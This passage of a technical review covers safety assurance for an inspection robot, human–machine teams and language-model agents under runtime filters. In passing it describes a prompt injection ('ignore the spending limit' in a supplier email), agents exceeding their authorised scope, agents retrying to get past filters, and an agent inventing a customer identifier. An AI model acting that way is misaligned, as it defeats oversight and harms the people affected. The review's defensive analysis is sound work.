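| Operator A | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Operator B | 912 | 38 | 950 |

Both operators are right 95% of the time, the same as the software alone. Operator A accepts everything and so provides no safeguard, while operator B catches three-quarters of the software's errors but also rejects 38 good suggestions. If most of the errors are workers misidentified as objects, B is much safer. The official therefore needs both acceptance rates and the overall accuracy.

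To estimate, to within 10 percentage points, how often operators accept wrong suggestions, the plant needs about 96 wrong suggestions. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, that takes about 1,900 requests. One robot would take more than two years to make that many requests, and a fleet of 100 would take about eight days. Someone would also have to establish afterwards what had really made each robot stop.

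Testers can measure operators' vigilance by inserting recorded scenes with known answers into ordinary shifts, without revealing which scenes they are. Because the scenes are recorded, an operator's mistake puts no worker at risk. Wrong suggestions should appear at roughly their natural rate. Making a fifth of the suggestions wrong would save time, but operators would soon learn to check everything and would look more vigilant than they are at work.

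Calibrated trust also requires operators to adjust their reliance as conditions change. If a system's suggestions are right 98% of the time by day but only 80% at night, an operator who accepts 95% of them on both shifts has not adjusted. To show whether operators adjust, a test must include enough wrong suggestions from each shift.

The trial should also match the workload operators will have in actual use. An operator responsible for one robot gets a request every ten operating hours and may have stopped paying attention, while one responsible for 100 robots gets a request every six minutes and may be in a hurry.

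## Proving properties of the human and machine together

A model checker could search every sequence of events between the robot and its operator, as it does for the robot's plans, if engineers modeled the operator too, but they usually have not. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reports that safety analyses traditionally include people only as a way of reducing the machine's hazards, although people fail too.

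The engineer has to decide how to model the person, and this choice affects which conclusions the model can support. The model can represent the person as following a procedure exactly, responding in any of several ways that include mistakes, or giving each response with a certain probability.

### An approval based on an old picture

Suppose the inspection robot has stopped because its camera has mistaken a coat on a hook for a person. It sends the remote operator a picture and a request to proceed. The operator is busy and answers 20 seconds later. Under the procedure, the operator should approve the request if the picture shows no worker and refuse it otherwise.

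A model of this needs only three facts: whether the robot is waiting or driving, whether a worker is in the aisle, and whether the picture shows one. That makes eight possible states. The property to check is

always (the robot sets off → no worker is in the aisle)

and the model checker finds this counterexample:

| Event | Robot | Aisle | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sends a picture and asks | Waiting | No worker | No worker |
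| A worker comes in and kneels by a valve | Waiting | Worker | No worker |
| The operator approves | Driving | Worker | No worker |

The operator has followed the procedure correctly. Numbering the questions solved the earlier problem with late answers, but it does not help here because this answer belongs to the current question. The camera was already reporting a person, so the worker's arrival does not prompt a new question, and only the scanner can still stop the robot.

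If workers arrive at the usual rate of one an hour, one will arrive during about 1 in 180 of the 20-second waits. At one request per ten operating hours, that happens about once every 1,800 operating hours, or every 18 hours in a fleet of 100. A 2,000-hour trial would probably include a case, but the testers might not notice it if the scanner worked.

One repair is to let the approval expire once the picture is more than 5 seconds old. The model checker still finds a counterexample, because a worker can walk 8 metres in that time. The robot therefore also has to check the path again just before it moves. The camera is no use for this, since it still takes the coat for a person, but the robot can compare a new laser scan with one it saved when it took the picture. If anything has appeared, it discards the approval and sends a new picture. The property now holds in every state the model can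 reach, provided that:

- the operator approves only pictures that show no worker
- the new scan reveals any worker who has come in
- nobody comes in between the scan and the robot's first movement.

Under these assumptions the expiry is no longer necessary, but the plant should keep it because a real scan may miss someone behind a pillar, and a shorter wait gives fewer people time to get there.

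### An operator who makes mistakes

The engineer drops the assumption about the operator by letting the modelled operator give either answer to any picture. The property then fails. The operator can approve a picture with a worker in it, and the comparison finds no change because the worker is in both scans. The braking requirement still holds, because the operator cannot override the scanner. Checking each property against an operator who may do anything is an easy way to find which ones depend on human judgement.

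This is often too pessimistic, so researchers allow only particular errors. Wang and Pinto describe studies that build Erik Hollnagel's categories of error, which include omitting or repeating a step, into a model of the operator's task. The model checker then searches for errors that break the specification. The result covers only the listed errors, and only where the model allows them. Cognitive models represent the reasoning that leads to a mistake, so engineers don't have to insert each error by hand, but their complexity makes them harder to verify.

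None of this shows how often a mistake will happen. The engineer needs probabilities to calculate that. Suppose one request in five concerns a real worker, and the operator wrongly approves one in 50 of those. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM would calculate one wrong approval per 2,500 operating hours, or one per 250 hours if the operator is tired and wrongly approves one in five. Both calculations are correct for the error rates assumed, but only observation of real operators can show which rate applies. Only one of the 12 groups of models that Wang and Pinto compare handles probabilities.

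Engineers can look for mode confusion, which contributed to the loss of the F-18, by building two models, one of how the machine behaves and one of how the operator believes it behaves. A model checker then searches for a state in which the two differ. For the inspection robot, it would find the operator's mistaken belief that the robot always waits for an answer. One proposal is to build the operator's model from questionnaires and refine it until it is safe, although Wang and Pinto say it is still difficult to get an accurate model from a person.

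### A co-pilot for an air taxi

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software co-pilot designed in a NASA-sponsored project to help in two scenarios. In one, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal, so the GPS position differs from the positions given by a laser sensor and an inertial sensor. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, so the pilot aborts the landing and the co-pilot suggests somewhere else to go.

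The team took its requirements from crew resource management, the training that teaches airline pilots to work together. Crew members who report something wait for an acknowledgement, and the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision. The co-pilot therefore reports an unreliable sensor and recommends another, but it switches only if the pilot agrees.

The team then described the pilot, the co-pilot and the sensors as connected components in AADL, a language for system architectures, and wrote contracts for the pilot and co-pilot. A tool called AGREE checks whether properties of the whole team follow from such contracts. It proved nine properties. The most interesting one says when an unreliable sensor may remain in use. At least one of these must be true:

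- the pilot disagreed that the sensor was unreliable
- the sensor became unreliable only in the present time step
- no reliable sensor was available in the previous step.

The proof assumes that the pilot answers every alert one time step later by agreeing or disagreeing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can impose a specification on a person. A display can enforce some of these requirements, for example by greying out the abort button when the aircraft is not landing, but it cannot make a busy pilot answer an alert. One of the nine properties, that the pilot responds to alerts, follows only because it is already part of the pilot's contract.

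"Reliable" also means only that a sensor's reported position is close to that of at least one other sensor. If two sensors drift together, both count as reliable and an accurate third sensor does not. A mistaken pilot can also keep a bad sensor in use by disagreeing with the alert. The theorem usefully establishes that the team follows its rules for choosing a sensor, but not that the position reported by the chosen sensor is correct.

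The real co-pilot also has to meet its contract. The team wrote the co-pilot as a set of rules in Soar, a system modelled on human reasoning, and tried it in a flight simulator. They then translated the rules automatically for the model checker nuXmv and ran 50 queries. They found nine errors, five of them in the co-pilot's design. For instance, the co-pilot did not check that a sensor was reliable before recommending a switch to it, although its contract required the check.

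The translation contained two errors. In one, a variable had the wrong type, and properties that should have failed came out as proved. An official can guard against this by asking whether the developer also gave the checker some properties known to be false.

The proofs also did not fully match reality. The finished co-pilot did not represent a "recommended" sensor, so the team checked the nearest equivalent of that part of the contract. They also gave nuXmv a description of how the aircraft behaves. Without that description, the checker produced absurd flights, such as one that stayed on the ground at full throttle, but it also found a case in which the sensors failed and recovered before the co-pilot had diagnosed the failure. Real sensors can do that, so this case deserves its own analysis.

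Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers from the pilot to future work. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project later analysed a delayed response as a fault, just as it would an equipment failure. Analysing delays is sensible because a late answer is probably the most common way for a pilot to depart from the contract. The team also let the co-pilot learn how early a particular pilot liked to be warned, and proved each of its requirements again for the resulting system.

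### Handing over a table leg

In the table-leg project, Webster, Western and colleagues compared a formal model of a person and a robot with what real people did (*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, 2016). The robot lets go of the leg only after its sensors confirm the person's gaze, hand position and pull. The team assumed that a factory would want at least 95% of handovers to succeed.

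The formal model, written for PRISM, represented a person who was never distracted and sensors that were right 95% of the time. It gave a success rate of almost 100%, because the robot could keep reading its sensors until they all agreed. In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The leg sometimes fell out of the gripper, which nobody had thought to include in the formal model. The real robot then dropped the leg in 3 of 100 trial grasps, so the simulator had overestimated the problem.

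Finally, ten volunteers did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice. Seven times the volunteer pulled too gently for the pressure sensor, and three times the tracking system lost the leg. The team adjusted the simulator to match and got 87.8% in 500 runs, one of which crashed the robot's software. They also changed the formal model so that a sensor error lasted for the whole handover, and added the drops and the crash. The four chances of success (pressure, tracking, grip and software) then multiply to

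0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

Webster and colleagues give the combined result as 87.9% ± 0.1%, which is far too precise, because 88 successes in 100 handovers are compatible with a true rate of roughly 80% to 93%. They had fitted both models to those same 100 handovers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Eight of the volunteers had experience in robotics, and all had practised first. The evidence that the robot misses the 95% target is still good, since less practised people would be unlikely to do better.

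The comparison was more valuable for what each method found that the others had missed:

| Method | What it added | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | In the model, only the software crash could keep the robot from reaching a decision | Dropped legs, until the team added them; all speeds and distances |
| Simulation | Dropped legs; the software crash | People closer than 10 cm to the robot |
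| Experiments | Gentle pulling; tracking errors; the true rate of drops | People who were not ready to take the leg |

The last gap affects the requirement most important for protecting the person's feet: the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. The formal model satisfied this requirement with probability 1, but the team had assumed that the sensors never wrongly report a person as ready. The experiments could not test this assumption because the volunteers were always ready. The simulation included 53 relevant cases, but its check defined "ready" as whatever the sensors reported. None of the three methods therefore gave evidence about the most dangerous sensor error. An official who saw only that the methods agreed on 88% would not have learned this.

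### Logics of belief and trust

Other researchers represent the person's beliefs in the logic itself. Wang and Pinto describe two analyses of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. One reproduced the finding that, just before the crash, the pilots believed none of the signals on their displays. The other used the accident to illustrate a pilot who does not know the state of the aircraft and is unaware of not knowing it. An engineer could use such a logic to require that a display never leave the pilot in that condition.

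Standard logics of knowledge assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. Suppose the inspection robot's operator knows that the robot restarts when its camera detects nobody, and that the camera can miss someone who is kneeling. In the logic, the operator also knows that the robot may drive at a kneeling technician, but a real operator may never have drawn that conclusion. Researchers have proposed several weaker logics to avoid this assumption.

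*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) defines trust by a person's beliefs about another agent, weighted by probability. Competence trust is the belief that the agent can do a task, and disposition trust is the belief that it is willing to. Dependence is the belief that the person needs the agent, or at least does better by relying on it.

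One example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests her money with him, the total grows to 40 dollars, which he can split equally with her or keep. If Alice thinks he will share with probability q, she can expect 20q dollars from investing and 10 from holding back, so if she cares only about money, she should invest only when q is more than a half. The logic can express how her belief changes as she observes Bob's actions, as well as statements such as "Alice will eventually trust Bob with probability at least 0.9".

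A proof that the operator will come to trust the robot is of little use to an official by itself, and might even be a warning. A more useful property would formalize calibrated trust by comparing the operator's belief with the robot's real success rate. The logic can express both probabilities, so this seems possible in principle. No algorithm can check every formula in the logic, because beliefs may depend on the whole history of events, but Huang and colleagues identify restricted cases that a computer can check. Someone would still have to supply the probabilities that describe a real operator's mind.

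### When people depart from the model

People skip steps, get tired and learn from experience, so a model of an operator may be accurate in the first week and wrong by the third month. Operators also adapt to safeguards. Once the inspection robot checks its path again after each approval, the operator may reasonably conclude that a quick glance at the picture is enough. The repair could therefore make one of its own assumptions less true. If wrong approvals rise from one in 50 to one in ten, they happen every 500 operating hours instead of every 2,500.

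This objection is serious for any result that relies on a well-behaved operator or a fixed error rate, but much weaker against a proof that holds whatever the operator does, such as the one for the scanner's brake. Developers should therefore prove as much as they can for an unrestricted operator and add assumptions about people only where a property needs them. The plant can then check each assumption in trials and keep checking it in service, for example by measuring the share of approvals that the operator gives in under a second.

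Measurement is also the least understood area. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues argue in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025) that the safety of new divisions of work between pilots and machines requires knowledge built on relevant, reproducible research. IDA, a US defence research institute, warns that the number of possible states grows even faster when a system shares perception and decisions with people, so developers will need much more experimentation than usual.

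### The claim that no method exists

The air-taxi and table-leg studies are relevant to CRUSER's claim that no current method links the safety of a whole system to requirements engineers can verify, particularly for human–machine teams. CRUSER adds in its outline that commanders will avoid even advanced systems if they cannot trust them but remain responsible for them.

The air-taxi study refutes the claim if the claim is taken literally. Bhattacharyya and colleagues started with properties of the pilot and co-pilot together and derived them from a separate contract for each. But they took the pilot's contract as an assumption, and they checked the co-pilot's rules against only an approximate version of its contract. The joint properties also concerned which sensor to use, not whether the aircraft would crash.

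The table-leg study linked a requirement for the whole team to measured failures of its parts, but only for one brief task with cooperative volunteers. Farrell and colleagues list extending that approach beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem. CRUSER's claim is wrong about short, scripted exchanges between a person and a machine, but close to right about a team that does a varied job all day. For the inspection robot, an engineer can prove much about one request and one answer. Nobody has shown how to derive the plant's limit of one harmful contact per million hours from a verified model of a whole shift, with its interruptions, shortcuts and changes of operator.

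## Language-model agents in operational roles

The inspection robot's agent chooses among five plans that an engineer wrote. Suppose the plant also installs an office agent that runs on a large language model. It reads the robot's findings and the maintenance records, opens work orders, buys spare parts and reschedules inspections. A manager tells it in ordinary English to "sort out the leaking pumps before the weekend", and the model works out the steps. It does this by generating text, some of which calls tools such as a database search or an order form. The result of each call goes back into the model, which uses it to generate the next call.

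### Which guarantees still apply

A model checker can search every state of an agent with written plans, but a language-model agent has no list of plans to search. Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* that model checking for multi-agent systems assumes well-defined transitions, which language-model agents lack. Engineers can still treat the model like an operator who may do anything, and prove what the surrounding software will allow. Such a proof can show that an order stays within set limits, but not that the order makes sense.

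Proofs about neural networks help even less with language models, because even a small model has billions of weights and an engineer would also have to define the set of all messages that mean "this pump is leaking". Defining that set is at least as hard as defining a person in pixels.

Testing becomes more expensive because behaviour varies between runs. The software usually picks each piece of text at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can lead to different actions. The 59 clean trials that would support a 95% success rate for takeovers would here cover only one request, and the manager may word the next one differently. (Developers can make the model always pick the likeliest text. This removes most of the variation between identical runs, but a small change in wording can still change the result.)

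The tools may also be open-ended. If one of them runs any command the model writes, nobody can list everything the agent might do. Ordinary language adds a weakness that the robot's agent does not have, called prompt injection. A supplier's email could contain the sentence "ignore the spending limit", and the model may obey it because it receives the email as text, just like the manager's request. Telling an agent to stay within bounds is not enough. In 2026, agents under test exceeded the scope their testers had authorised.

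Runtime assurance still works where a simple program can measure the limit and respond safely when the agent is about to cross it. For example, such a program can block orders above €500 that lack approval, but it cannot measure whether an order is foolish.

### Turning instructions into formal rules

Researchers are trying to enforce such limits by turning instructions into formal rules, checking plans against those rules before they run, and blocking forbidden actions during execution. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of this work from 2022 to 2026 and concludes that the rules are the bottleneck.

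Take the plant's instruction that the agent may buy a part only after a supervisor has approved it. A language model might translate this, for each order, as

always (buy → eventually approved)

which lets the agent buy the part on Monday and get approval on Friday. The right formula is

(not buy) until approved

with the weak "until", since the supervisor may never approve. Both are valid formulas, so a program that checks only the grammar would accept either.

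The Planetarium benchmark tests how well language models translate task descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for a planner's starting situation and goal. Dantas and colleagues report that 96.1% of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o were grammatical, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the benchmark covers planning problems rather than safety rules, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would translate the plant's instruction.

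For translation into temporal logic, the review reports accuracy of 44% to 86%, depending on how the tool handled ambiguity. At 86%, a set of ten rules would be entirely correct only about 22% of the time if errors are independent. Someone who understands the plant therefore has to review each rule, preferably by testing it on sequences it should reject.

### Checking before the agent acts

If the agent produces a complete plan, a program can check it before the first action. Dantas and colleagues found that verified systems of this kind handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Longer sequences are possible when developers fix the workflow beforehand as a diagram of steps and branches. The tool AgentProof checks diagrams of up to 5,000 steps in under a second. In a trial on 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule about where a person must give approval.

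But many agents have no complete plan to check. The office agent, for example, decides whether to order a seal only after reading the last inspection's findings.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, avoid this problem by proving something about the filter that will judge each action. The work before deployment has four steps:

1. A language model turns a request, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, into a short program that allows or denies an action. It also writes conditions that the program must meet.
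2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading itself.
3. The system generates tests and corrects the program until it passes them, up to a maximum number of attempts.
4. A verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the program meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model for another attempt.

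For the plant's spending limit, the statement to prove might be

{price ≥ 0} program {if it allows the order, then price ≤ 500 or a supervisor has approved}

where the first bracket holds what must be true beforehand and the last what must be true afterwards. Once the agent is working, the verified program judges every action before it happens.

The team tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks that include prompt injection and tampering with the agent's memory. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model. None succeeded with VeriGuard, but none succeeded either when the team simply asked a language model whether each action broke the policy. The agent completed more tasks with VeriGuard than with this simpler check. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 63% of its tasks under attack, against 40% with the simpler check. With Claude Sonnet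 4 the figures were 85% and 68%, although an undefended agent completed 89%.

The contribution of formal verification is also doubtful. When the team added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success fell to zero before they added formal verification. Verification could still matter for cases outside the benchmark, but these results do not show that it does.

The guarantee has two weak points, both in steps performed by a language model. First, a model writes the conditions, so a user has to confirm that they express what was meant, as Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge. Second, a model extracts the facts that the verified program evaluates. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, the text gives one recipient's email address but identifies another only as "Dona Jhonson", and the extraction step supplies dona@example.com. That may be a good guess, but the program would then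 work correctly and still approve an address that nobody had given.

### Blocking forbidden actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language in which people write the filter's rules directly. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions under which it applies) and an enforcement (what happens then). One of their examples concerns an agent that can send money:

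```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the user asks the agent to pay Bob, and Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes through. If the agent has instead picked a new colleague also called Bob, the software pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a prepared action, or make the language model reconsider. The test for family members is ordinary program code, so the rule is only as reliable as that code.

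Wang and colleagues wrote rules for three kinds of agent:

- **Household robot, in simulation.** Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With rules it carried out none. It also completed slightly fewer of the safe tasks, 54% instead of 59%.
- **Agent that writes and runs code.** The paper reports that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. Its detailed results list 422 occasions when the agent went to run code after a risky request, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The higher figure seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault.
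- **Self-driving software.** The rules prevented the violation in all eight scenarios, but the rules came from earlier work on the same scenarios. The software was also a conventional driving system, so this result says little about language models.

Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the household and code agents needed 10 to 25 seconds for a task.

These results are good but apply only to known dangers, because people wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. When a language model wrote the rules instead, they stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One rule prohibited pouring any liquid, which would protect the laptop but also prevent watering houseplants. Another did not cover the danger of putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

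Filters can also predict violations. ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues describe, learns from earlier runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation and intervenes when the probability gets too high. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. The remaining 35% of unsafe behaviour might be acceptable if it led to a broken cup, but not if it led to a fire.

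### What blocking does to the task

Consider an invented task of 20 steps. The agent proposes something unsafe at 5% of steps, independently of the other steps, and the filter blocks 94% of those proposals. The chance that an unsafe action gets through at a given step is 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003, and the chance of a block is 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.047. If the task continues after each block, then over 20 steps

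P(at least one unsafe action) = 1 − 0.997²⁰ ≈ 6%

P(at least one block) = 1 − 0.953²⁰ ≈ 62%

Without the filter, 64% of tasks would contain an unsafe action, so the filter makes the agent far safer. But most tasks now meet an obstacle, and the outcome depends on what the agent does next. Suppose it finds a safe alternative after a share r of the blocks and otherwise fails the task. If nothing else goes wrong, the share of tasks it completes safely is (0.95 + 0.047r)²⁰:

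| Blocks after which the agent recovers | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 90% | 86% |
| All | 94% |

An agent can also get past the filter by retrying. If it keeps trying after each block, nine out of ten new attempts are unsafe, and each unsafe attempt has the same 6% chance of getting through, then about a third of tasks will contain an unsafe action instead of 6%. Limiting the number of attempts helps if the software ends the task or calls a person when the limit is reached.

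How the filter responds therefore matters a great deal. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses with Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack:

| Response to a violation | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 38% | 0% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 45% | 0% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 62% | 12% |
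| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 63% | 0% |

An agent can ignore an explanation that comes without a block, and has to guess what went wrong when it is blocked without an explanation. Combining the two did best on both counts. Agent-C, another system in the review by Dantas and colleagues, steers the language model towards a permitted tool call as it generates text. With GPT-5, this raised rule compliance from 84% to 100% and task completion from 66% to 71%, so enforcement does not have to reduce the work done.

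### The study behind the 94%

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two small language models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent had to verify each customer's identity, get confirmation before making irreversible changes, and use only customer and order numbers it had actually obtained. In the version with a verifier, the same language model also checked each proposed action against these rules and could send it back up to three times.

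| Model and tasks | Completed: no verifier | Completed: verifier | Completed safely: no verifier | Completed safely: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier blocked 94% of forbidden proposals by GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to the agents finding other unsafe routes, and they list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", the rate of safe success. The table does not support that wording, because agents without a verifier did no better.

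The main violation was inventing identifiers. In one case a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop had a matching record, and the agent completed the task in the wrong person's name. The 94% is hard to interpret because nearly every task that GPT-OSS-20B completed in the shop still contained a violation. The verifier probably missed many invented identifiers because they look much like real ones. Sah and colleagues propose having an ordinary program check whether each identifier has already appeared in the session. A program seems better suited to this check than a second opinion from the same model, although they have not tested the proposal.

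The verifier also roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models had to process. The study did not include larger models, which might recover from blocks much better.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for their nine main claims on a four-step scale from medicine. None is rated "High", two are "Moderate" and seven are "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The translation figures and the result on safe completion are both rated "Very Low". One person selected the studies, and when the team repeated the search, it found only 13 of the original 38 studies and 11 others that belonged in the review. An official should treat 65% and 94% as results from particular experiments and ask the developer for the same measurements on the proposed job.

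### Bounded roles

The case for approving the plant's office agent depends on restricting what it can do. A typed tool accepts only specified kinds of value, such as a pump from the plant's list and a quantity from 1 to 10. Engineers can then prove that no order exceeds €500 without approval, whatever the model generates. If the system holds every order for a day before sending it to the supplier, a person can cancel the bad ones.

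Luong Tuan and Sanyal call the description of an agent's role an operational envelope. It lists the permitted actions, the subjects the agent may deal with, the properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and a level of autonomy, which ranges from suggesting actions to carrying them out and reporting afterwards. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction, file a report or call a person, but it may not approve a loan, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, would also record who holds each obligation and permission, so that somebody can trace an agent's action to a responsible person.

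The evidence is best for simple permissions. On a test of who may see which hospital records, VeriGuard made no errors. On a test of what users may do on websites, it caught at least 99% of violations, though 5% to 9% of its refusals were mistaken.

An agent can also make mistakes while staying within its operating envelope. Luong Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Their method of generating test cases covered only 48% of the relevant regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for a common alternative.

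An agent can cause harm through actions that are individually small or reversible. A hundred orders of €490 would each be allowed under a €500 limit per order, so the plant also needs a limit on total spending. The agent can reschedule a postponed inspection the next day, but that will be too late if the pump fails overnight.

### Where harm is immediate

Now suppose the plant lets the agent open and close valves. In the invented task, three steps in a thousand were unsafe and got past the filter. At that rate, an agent that takes one step a minute would take an unsafe one about every 5.6 hours. Even if only one such step in 1,000 hurt somebody, that would be one injury in about 5,600 hours, or 180 times the rate of harm the plant tolerates from its robot. Nobody could cancel the step the next day. Blocking a step might also be dangerous, because if the agent has opened one valve and the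 filter stops it from opening the next, pressure may build up between them.

This judgement could change if a separate interlock kept the pressure safe whatever the agent commanded, because the official could then approve the role on the evidence for the interlock. By the same reasoning, a language model could be allowed to choose which pump the inspection robot visits next, because the scanner makes the robot brake for workers on any route, but not to change the scanner's trigger distance.

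## Proposals for a rigorous foundation for autonomous agents

Each protection in the plant has its own justification. A distance formula supports the robot's scanner, a search through every state supports the robot's plans, and a short program keeps the office agent under its spending limit. If the plant buys a new kind of machine, its engineers have to redo most of this work. Some researchers want a general method for producing guarantees for any autonomous system, including one that runs on a language model. Their proposals differ in what engineers would have to model and prove, and much of the work is still at the planning stage.

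### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most ambitious proposal. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally with a limit on risk that society has agreed on.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

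Many proofs about neural networks relate an input to an output, such as a picture to a label. A world model would let engineers prove something about the outcome, such as whether a worker gets hurt. For the inspection robot, the model would have to describe the brakes, the floor and the way people walk. The specification would be the limit of one harmful contact per million hours, and the verifier would calculate an upper bound on the contact rate. The camera's neural network could remain opaque as long as the verifier could still bound the effects of its mistakes.

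The world model has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. If the plant has records of how often the floor is wet, engineers can use a probability. If nobody can justify a probability, as with what a worker will do next, the model contains a set of possible behaviours, and the specification must hold for all of them. The robot's trigger distance of 3.28 m follows this approach, because it allows for a worker walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, however likely that is. Choosing the set is a compromise. If it included people running at 6 m/s, the robot would have to brake for anything within 9 m and would rarely reach the end of an aisle.

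Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low on the scale | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | People judge results by intuition | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
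| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read |

One system can mix levels, so the plant could combine an exact model of the brakes with a rougher model of the workers. But strong guarantees require the verifier to at least establish how much it has left unchecked.

The paper sketches applications that range from translating software between programming languages to a "climate agent" that would verifiably stabilise the climate. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. It does give a simple formula for what a certificate is worth. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

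(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the plant's model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in any given hour, a proof gives 99% confidence over 1,000 hours but only about 92% over a year of continuous operation. Although most errors in the model would hurt nobody, deriving the plant's limit from this formula alone would require engineers to show that the model is wrong at most once in a million hours. That takes about 3 million hours of observation without an error, which is as long as the trial the proof was supposed to replace. Splitting the model into separate assumptions helps, because engineers can measure how fast people walk without waiting for an accident.

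### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple, with £59 million. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper". An AI system would propose, for example, how to balance an electricity grid, and the gatekeeper would let the proposal through only with a proof that it was safe. ARIA hoped working examples would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

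The programme has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped the strand that would have developed specialised machine learning, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme description from mid-2026, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

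ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now has two parts. The first is a set of open-source tools that AI agents would use to write models, specifications and proofs, which people would audit. The second applies such methods, at first to cybersecurity. The autumn 2026 call invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. A separate partner will attack each finished system. This round has no results yet, as the current deadline is 31 October 2026 and applicants will hear a month later.

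Some of the physical work has continued. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes, and is developing and testing tools with industrial partners. This groundwork is useful, but it is still some way from a physical system that operates under a proved guarantee.

The new plan is more likely to produce something that works. But under it, the programme's main effort no longer tests the claim that matters most for the plant, which is that engineers can model a real site, with people in it, well enough for a proof to be useful.

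### DARPA's programmes

ARIA's cybersecurity work has a precedent in DARPA's earlier HACMS programme. Ammann reports that the programme's formally verified components, including the small operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. This is the best demonstration behind any of these proposals, but engineers could write down the correct behaviour of that software and did not have to specify good judgement.

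DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme sought to assure systems with learned components throughout their operation, not only up to approval. Farrell and colleagues describe its underwater-vehicle project, in which the team broke the mission's main objective down into a structured safety argument, addressed faults and battery management, and used software to monitor the vehicle during the mission. These measures did not provide a single guarantee for the whole mission.

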